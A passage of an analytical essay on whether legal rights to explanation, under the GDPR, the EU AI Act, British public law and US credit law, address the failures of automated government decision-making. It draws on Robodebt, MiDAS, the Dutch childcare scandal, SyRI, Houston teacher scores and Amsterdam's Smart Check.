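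It is still uncertain how strongly officials must rely on a score before it counts as a decision. If the benefits office freezes payments to all 500 households at the top of its list, the score plainly counts. It probably does too if a clerk reviews each freeze but changes fewer than one in a hundred, as clerks did in the Polish job centres. If clerks read the files first and drop half the cases, the office could fairly say people make the decisions. The claimant might then have no right to an explanation under Article 15, even though the score was the only reason anyone opened her file.

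A public body would usually rely on the exception for decisions that a law authorises. The CJEU said such a law must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state her view and challenge the decision. It left the German court to decide whether Germany's scoring statute qualified. That statute requires the data to be "demonstrably relevant" to the prediction and forbids scores based only on addresses. A statistical correlation could presumably satisfy the relevance requirement, so an agency could comply without knowing why a factor such as moving house should matter.

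### The refused phone contract

The CJEU settled much of the older dispute in a case about a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. An Austrian phone company turned down a customer, CK, because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had used an automated assessment to conclude that she could not afford it. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not told her enough. The agency gave her no further information, and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

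The court that then took up her case asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have earned the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account.

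In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The agency had to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, briefly and in plain language, so that she could understand which data it had used and contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow them. The court added that a system's complexity does not excuse its owner from explaining it. It seems to follow that an office unable to explain its black-box model cannot lawfully use it for decisions of this kind, though the court did not say so directly.

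They ruled that an organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. This arrangement also partly addresses the problem of checking whether an explanation is true. CK noticed a problem because the agency's account contradicted the refusal, but she probably would not have noticed a more plausible false account. An authority with access to the model could test the account, as Bordt and colleagues recommend.

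Article 23 of the GDPR also allows governments to restrict these rights by legislation for certain public purposes, including social security. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and must leave the essence of the right intact. A legislature could probably let a benefits office withhold the exact threshold from claimants who might exploit it, but it would have trouble justifying a law that let the office tell them nothing.

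The right is also slow to enforce, while a claimant whose rent money is frozen would need an explanation within days. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. CK had a final judgment in her favour in October 2019, but more than five years later her case went back to a court in Vienna, which had to apply the CJEU's answer.

### What would satisfy the ruling

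The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. But a single counterfactual would probably not be enough. The claimant must be able to understand which data the office used, and a letter saying only that one fewer change of address would have kept her off the list would omit her late report and her months without work. A letter that listed all three facts and gave the effect of changing each would have a much better chance of meeting that requirement.

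An attribution could name all the data in a few lines. But the comparison group it uses played no part in selecting the claimant, so a court might doubt that the attribution describes the procedure "actually applied". The office could reduce this problem by naming the group. It would also have to avoid versions of the method that attribute influence to facts the model never uses.

Explaining decisions with a simpler model that imitates the real one is riskier still, because for some households the office would describe a procedure it had not applied to them. A readable points table avoids this problem because the table is both the model and the explanation. The office should still add a sentence or two in ordinary language, since many claimants would find even a short formula hard to follow.

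None of these explanations would have to include the reason moving house predicts overpayments. The judges relied on official guidelines that call for the rationale behind a decision "or" the criteria for it. The claimant could receive everything Article 15 requires and still not understand why the two are linked, a problem Selbst and Barocas call non-intuitiveness.

### Decisions that officials make with a model's help

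Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR misses. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if an official makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already give her the same right.

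This wording may require less explanation of a black-box model than the GDPR does. The office could tell the claimant that the system ranked her household 212th of 50,000, that officials investigate the first 500, and that an official froze her payments because two bank deposits did not match her declared income. This would describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision without explaining the ranking. The claimant could at least respond to the point about the deposits. A court might require more, particularly if the official had looked for a reason to freeze her payments only because of the rank.

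It is unclear when the right in Article 86 begins. The Omnibus law delayed the high-risk duties for systems like the benefits office's to December 2027, but the AI Act as a whole became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The Omnibus did not postpone the section containing Article 86, so on a literal reading people can already use it. But it did postpone the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and an office could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until those rules apply. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses. Until a court decides, she would be safer relying on the GDPR where it applies.

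The European Commission also proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 of the GDPR, partly to make the exception for contracts easier to use. The Digital Omnibus on AI did not make this change. It amends only the AI Act and two regulations on aviation and machinery, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Any change to Article 22 would require separate legislation.

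### Public law in Britain

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and loosened it in 2025. Lord Sales (2025) explains in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* that the general prohibition on automated decisions now covers only those that use specially sensitive data, such as medical records. Organisations may automate other significant decisions if they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. No British court had interpreted the new provisions when he spoke, and British courts do not have to follow the CJEU's recent rulings.

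Britain has no general statute on AI, so Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, expects judicial review to fill some of the gaps. In judicial review, a court asks whether an authority acted fairly, rationally and within its legal powers, and generally does not ask whether it made the best decision. Sales connects the demand for fairness with agency by citing an earlier ruling that fair procedure respects people as responsible agents, who should have a chance to take part in decisions about them.

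An authority that defends its decision in court owes a duty of candour, which requires it to disclose all relevant material about how it reached that decision. Sales warns that officials who use a black box may be unable to explain the decision, even to defend it. The benefits office could disclose every weight and log without giving the judge a reason for its decision. It is less certain whether the office would lose on that ground alone, because English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, though fairness often requires them.

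One of Sales's two main cases shows how much a readable rule helps a claimant in court. The government based Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes, on the wages a claimant received in each monthly period. If payday fell on a weekend and the employer paid early, two months' wages could land in one period, and the benefit fell sharply. The government defended this as a simple rule that computers could apply to millions of people, but the Court of Appeal held in 2020 that it was irrational. The claimants could show how the published rule went wrong, but they might have had no rule to point to if a learned model had treated them just as badly because of a pattern in past data.

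### Whether people can foresee what the police will do

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and allows the state to interfere with it only "in accordance with the law". A law must permit the interference, people must be able to find that law and foresee how officials will apply it, and it must protect them against arbitrary use. These requirements resemble Fuller's demand for public and clear rules, except that a person can enforce them in court.

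Sales's other case applied this test to machine learning in policing. From 2017, South Wales Police used cameras to scan the faces of people in public places and compare them with a watch list. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged this, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal found that the legal framework left individual officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where to use the cameras.

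The police could fix both defects by adopting rules on who may go on the watch list and where officers may point the cameras. They would not have to explain how the face-matching software works. In a case like this, foreseeability seems compatible with a black box, as long as the law tightly controls its use.

The requirement that people be able to foresee interference is harder to satisfy if the model itself chooses whom to stop or which streets to patrol. Limits on officers' discretion would then achieve little, because the choice would depend on weights that nobody could foresee. A readable model would help if the police published it, though they might fear that offenders would exploit it. A counterfactual or an attribution would come too late, because both explain a decision after the police have made it. The best alternative is probably legislation that names the facts a model may use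 and the purposes it may serve. People could then foresee the limits of the interference, though not whether it will happen to them.

Bridges also won on equality law. Public authorities in Britain must consider how to eliminate discrimination, and the court held that the police should have satisfied themselves, directly or through independent checks, that the software did not have an unacceptable racial bias. Testing the software for bias would meet this duty and does not require a readable model. A counterfactual sent to one person would not meet it, because bias shows up only across many cases.

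### A secret score at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge referred to his high COMPAS risk scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he had been denied due process because the company that owned COMPAS would not reveal how the tool weighed the facts, so he could not test whether the scores were accurate.

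In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he could check the questionnaire answers and public records that went into his COMPAS risk scores. The trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. The court held that judges may consider a COMPAS score but must not let it determine the sentence, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing the score must also carry warnings, including that the method is secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about its treatment of minorities.

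Kirat and colleagues read the case, along with a ruling about teachers in Houston, as establishing a constitutional right to explainability. This seems too generous to the Wisconsin court, which did not require a counterfactual, an attribution, or a readable model. A warning that a score may be unreliable gives the judge a reason to be careful with it, but the defendant still doesn't learn what raised his score. Checking the inputs would reveal a wrong number of arrests, but not that the formula gave arrests too much weight.

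The case also depends on a distinction between scores that inform a decision and scores that effectively determine it, which the CJEU later treated with more suspicion. Loomis lost partly because his score was supposedly only one consideration among several, while OQ won because lenders nearly always followed the scores they received. A judge may sincerely believe that a score made no difference and be mistaken, and Loomis had no practical way to show that his score had affected his sentence.

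### The reasons for refusing a loan

American lenders must tell a refused applicant more than Loomis was told. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles the applicant to the specific reasons for a refusal. Under its implementing regulation, the lender must disclose the principal reasons, which must be facts it actually scored. It may not simply say that she failed to reach the required score. According to the official commentary, disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

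Under the commentary, a lender must disclose a fact that counted against an applicant even if she cannot see what it has to do with credit, but need not say how or why it counted. It may therefore write "length of residence" without saying whether she had lived at her address for too long or too short a time. A woman refused for this reason after three years at one address would probably take it as advice to stay there, although under the 1980 scorecard that Taylor described, a recent move would have earned her 12 more points.

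A counterfactual alone would often not satisfy the rule, because it can leave out a principal reason. An attribution fits the rule better, and the commentary permits two methods of choosing reasons that closely resemble attribution. The lender may compare the points an applicant received for each fact with the average for all applicants or with the average for applicants who only just passed.

These methods can disagree because the main reason for a score can change with the comparison group, as it did for the benefits claimant. A lender with only a few facts could list them all, but one with forty facts and room for four reasons could leave out different facts depending on the method. Its notice would follow the commentary whichever method it used.

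In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, told lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The bureau withdrew dozens of its guidance documents in May 2025, and lenders can expect less pressure from it. But the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, which withdrawing guidance does not change. A lender with a readable model could meet this duty easily and let the applicant do both calculations herself, but the law does not entitle her to see the model.

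## How far opacity caused the failures of automated government

A right to see the model would have done little for many of the people harmed by automated government. Officials in Australia and Michigan used arithmetic simple enough to do by hand when they accused hundreds of thousands of people. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a learned model helped choose whom to check, but a harsh law determined what those families had to repay. Secrecy was the main issue in two court cases, one over a Dutch fraud-detection system and the other over Houston's scores for teachers, but neither court needed to find that the method was too complex to understand.

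### Averaged incomes and the burden of proof

From July 2015 to November 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid social security. A person's benefit depended on what she earned each fortnight, but the scheme relied on income totals from the tax office, usually for a whole year. It spread the total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported. If the average was higher, she had to explain the difference or repay the benefit.

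Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. Her average was

(13 × A$2,000) / 26 = A$1,000

The scheme would treat her as having hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she spent on benefits. It used no machine learning, and anyone who knows the method can see the mistake. The legal defect is also easy to explain. As a lawyer says in LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an annual figure cannot show what someone earned in a particular past fortnight.

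According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million. Some of the supposed debts went back to 2010, so people had to find years-old payslips. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the letters did not explain why or how a debt arose, and that during certain periods they did not include a contact number.

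Officials hid the legal advice more than the formula. In 2014, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that one official intentionally misled another department while the proposal was being prepared, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people. The Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the scheme ran for more than two years afterwards.

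In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the court declared that debts based only on averaging were invalid, but the judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known they were invalid. A royal commission later published thousands of internal documents, which supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to its legality. That claim never went to trial, but in June 2026 the court approved a settlement of up to A$548.5 million, in addition to A$112 million from 2021.

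Publishing the formula at the start would probably have helped, but it might not have stopped the scheme. Critics had publicly attacked the averaging by the end of 2016, and a tribunal had repeatedly rejected it as proof of a debt. The government continued the scheme until late 2019, so understanding the rule was of limited use to people while officials could ignore their objections.

Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. From October 2013 to August 2015, a system called MiDAS searched for fraud using fixed rules, one of which spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have worked while claiming. MiDAS sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked, and treated failure to reply within ten days as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty was four times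 the amount in dispute, plus repayment and interest.

About 40,000 people faced such accusations. When the state reviewed more than 22,000 findings the system had made without human involvement, it concluded that 93 per cent were wrong. The Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people could sue the state for damages over seizures that violated due process, and the state settled for $20 million.

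A readable model would have changed nothing in either case, because the rules were already simple. The agencies should have had to prove what a person earned in the weeks in question, and Michigan should not have treated a failure to reply as an admission of guilt. An official who read each file might have caught many of the errors, although reviewers often defer to software.

### A harsh law and a risk model

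The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved machine learning, but the effect of the technology is hard to separate from that of the law. For years, the tax authority interpreted the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit if they broke a condition. A parent who received €10,000 but could not show that she had paid the last €200 of her own share of the childcare bill might have to return it all. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019.

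A summary by the University of Antwerp attributes the first large group of victims to a risk-detection algorithm that was extremely accurate at finding mistakes. The authority reclaimed an average of €27,500 to €30,000 from parents, who had to pay in full and could not pay in instalments. A less accurate system would have done less harm here, because it would have missed more mistakes and fewer families would have faced ruinous demands.

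The authority also used a learned model to choose which claims to check. NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021) reports that the authority used the model from April 2013 to July 2020 and that it gave higher risk scores to people on low incomes. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials who reviewed high-scoring applications did not learn why the model had selected those applications.

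With an interpretable model, those officials would have seen that a low income counted against a family. They might have objected, or they might have defended it because poorer parents received larger benefits, so their mistakes could cost the state more. If the authority had then removed income from the model and continued to check the same number of families, different people would have received demands that were just as large.

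*System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) cites an estimate that the authority wrongly treated 26,000 benefit recipients as deliberate frauds. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. According to BTW Media, a parliamentary inquiry in 2024 blamed all three branches of the state because politicians demanded tougher enforcement and passed rigid laws, officials treated signals as grounds for suspicion, and courts upheld the results. The model was one of several causes, and probably not the largest.

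### Secret formulas in The Hague and Houston

Another Dutch system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), combined government records on tax, benefits, housing and other matters to identify people who might be committing fraud. The government refused to publish the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour. It also had no duty to tell people individually that the system had flagged them, so they could be investigated without knowing that SyRI had prompted it.

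In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court considered the safeguards too weak for anyone to verify whether the intrusion was justified. It did not find that SyRI was too complex to understand. The government said that SyRI did not use self-learning methods, but the court could not check this and noted that the legislation did not rule them out.

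Agencies had used SyRI in only a few neighbourhoods, and nobody has established how many people it harmed. A one-page table would have had the same defect if the government had kept it secret too. The court also did not decide whether a published black-box model with strict independent checks would be lawful.

The software company SAS sold Houston's school district scores that estimated how much each teacher had improved her pupils' test results. The district used low scores as grounds for ending teachers' contracts. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score.

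In 2017 a federal court ruled that the teachers could take their due process claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. It rejected their argument that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for decisions. The district then agreed in a settlement not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. Eric Loomis, by contrast, could only check the facts that went into his secret risk score.

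A published formula would have helped the teachers, but they would also have needed other people's data to check their scores, because each score depended partly on the results of other teachers' pupils. A teacher who found a mistake might still have been unable to get her score changed. The district admitted that mistakes occurred but would not correct them promptly, partly because rerunning the analysis for one teacher could change all the others' scores.

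### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam tried to avoid all these problems. Its Smart Check model was supposed to decide which new welfare applications deserved investigation, so that the city could investigate fewer people and find more invalid applications among them. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city chose an explainable boosting machine, an additive model of the kind that Rudin favours, with 15 features, none of which recorded gender or ethnic background. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model showed which data had led it to recommend an investigation.

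The city also consulted a council of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports says the council sharply criticised the project. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) mentions only that the council gave valuable input. Both descriptions may be correct, but the city went ahead, so the council evidently had no veto.

In early tests, the model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of all applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7 per cent of all Dutch applicants. Among the applicants it flagged, however, it was wrong about 33.3 per cent of the non-Dutch and 39.6 per cent of the Dutch. Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first measure but better on the second because the model flagged a much larger share of them. The city decided to equalise the first measure, because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly.

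To do this, the city changed how much weight past cases had in training. It gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities who had deserved investigation and less to those who had not, and did the reverse for applicants with non-Western nationalities. In tests, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

The city then used the model on real applications for about three months in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. The number of investigations rose, but each was about as likely to find a problem as before. The city abandoned the project that November.

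Part of the trouble lay in the training data. Investigators had considered more than half of the past cases worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of applicants. Suppose a model catches 70 per cent of the cases that deserve investigation and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the rest. If half of all cases deserve it, the model is right about 70 per cent of the people it flags. If only 7 per cent do, it is right about

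(0.07 × 0.70) / (0.07 × 0.70 + 0.93 × 0.30) ≈ 15 per cent

Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have reduced the excess investigations, but it found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Being able to read all 15 features did not let anyone predict the reversal. The city discovered it by counting mistakes in each group, which it could also have done with a black-box model.

Openness still had a practical benefit. Amsterdam disclosed its code and documents as soon as the journalists asked, and ran their tests for them on data it could not legally share. It also stopped after one pilot, while Robodebt lasted more than four years.

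### Comparing the causes

| Case | Technique | What was hidden, and by whom | People affected | Finding or outcome | Would an interpretable model have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed rule that averaged income | Officials hid legal doubts and did not explain the debts | About 433,000 | Court declared debts based only on averaging invalid; large settlements | No, the rule was already simple |
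| MiDAS | Fixed rules | The agency gave little or no notice of the accusation and its basis | About 40,000 | State review found 93% of more than 22,000 automated findings wrong; $20 million settlement | No, the rules were already simple |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Error detection and a learned risk model | The tax authority did not say why the model selected a family | An estimated 26,000 wrongly treated as frauds | Inquiry blamed all three branches of the state | Partly: it might have exposed unfair selection, but not reduced the demands |
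| SyRI | Undisclosed risk model | The government hid the model, the indicators and often the fact of selection | Unknown | Legislation breached the right to private life | Only if the government had published it |
| Houston | Statistical score | The vendor hid the method | Unknown | Due process claim could go to trial; district settled | Partly: teachers also needed other pupils' data and a way to correct errors |
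| Amsterdam Smart Check | Learned, interpretable model | Very little | Applicants during a three-month pilot | City abandoned it | No, the model was already interpretable |

The cases are fairly strong evidence that changing the model would not have fully solved the problem in any of them, while changing procedure or law would have prevented most of the harm in several. Australia could have required proof of income for each fortnight. The Dutch legislature could have limited repayments to the amount a parent had wrongly received. Houston could have refused to buy scores that nobody could check.

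These failures also made one another worse. Having to disprove an accusation is a burden for anyone, but it is impossible for someone who never receives the letter. Someone whose letter gives no explanation does not know which records to look for.

A complex model can even be fairly easy to challenge if its output is a plain factual claim. French tax officials have used image recognition to find undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs. By one account, it is wrong 30 per cent of the time and has mistaken solar panels for pools. A homeowner can challenge that mistake by sending the tax office a photograph of her solar panels, without understanding the neural network. No photograph or document would show that the claimant at the benefits office is not "high risk". Opacity therefore matters most when a model predicts or judges something that the affected person cannot check.

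The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that where government automates decisions, people should have a clear route to review and a plain-language explanation of the process. It also recommended that agencies make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and suggested a public body to audit them. An agency could do most of this with a black-box model, but it would struggle to explain in plain language how the model worked.

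### Language models in government

Sales observes that chatbots make it much easier for civil servants without technical training to use AI in their work. He cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of British government bodies were piloting AI or planning to use it. An office may therefore start relying on a language model without a formal project like Amsterdam's and the tests it would include.

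ProPublica reported in June 2025 that staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had used a language model to identify contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. Their program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and the model invented the value of some contracts. In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report on automated welfare penalties in Australia. Deloitte had prepared the report partly with a language model, and the report cited works that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a judge in a Robodebt case.

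Outsiders found these errors by reading the program in one case and looking up the references in the other, without understanding how the models worked internally. This method would be much less effective if a caseworker asked a chatbot whether a claimant's letter seemed honest, because there would be nothing to look up. Neither example involved decisions about individual claimants, which still have little public documentation.

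### Failures that are harder to detect

The cases that become public may be a misleading sample. A Robodebt recipient who kept her payslips could prove that the debt was false, and thousands of people with the same complaint could find one another. A household that a learned model wrongly selects may see only a request for bank statements. When the investigation finds nothing, the household still has no evidence that the selection was unfair. Discrimination may show up only when somebody compares thousands of files.

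Even a moderate difference in detection rates could distort the record. Suppose 100 simple systems and 100 complex ones fail, and outsiders discover 30 per cent of the simple failures but only 5 per cent of the complex ones. The public would know of 35 failures, 30 of them (86 per cent) in simple systems. Someone who looked only at those cases would wrongly conclude that complexity was rarely the problem.

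Several facts suggest that this bias is real. Lighthouse Reports spent more than a year trying to obtain comparable code and data in other investigations. Rotterdam told Lighthouse's journalists that it had never run code to test whether its welfare-fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Without such checks, an authority can truthfully report that it knows of no discrimination even if its model discriminates.

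Documented cases have begun to include learned models as journalists get access to them. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that Sweden's social insurance agency stopped using a model that selected people for fraud investigations. A press investigation had criticised the model in November 2024, and the data protection authority became involved in June 2025.

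The Rotterdam case suggests, however, that secrecy can be a greater obstacle to finding bias than complexity. According to *Rotterdam Risk Score*, journalists used freedom of information laws to get the code, training data and model, and found that the model appeared to discriminate by gender and language skill. With that access, they did not need an interpretable model to find the problem. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* argues that the city could have identified the biases beforehand by examining the model's categories.

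Nobody knows how many failures of black-box models have gone unnoticed, so the rejoinder weakens any claim that such models cause few failures. The evidence that simple rules can do enormous harm, and that a readable model can fail, is unaffected. An office could reduce the uncertainty by investigating some households at random and comparing the results with those for the households the model scored highest. If 30 of 100 randomly chosen households had received overpayments, and so had 150 of the 500 with the highest scores, the model would be no better than chance. The office could learn this without examining the model's weights, though it would need many more random checks to find out whether the model was unfair to a small group.
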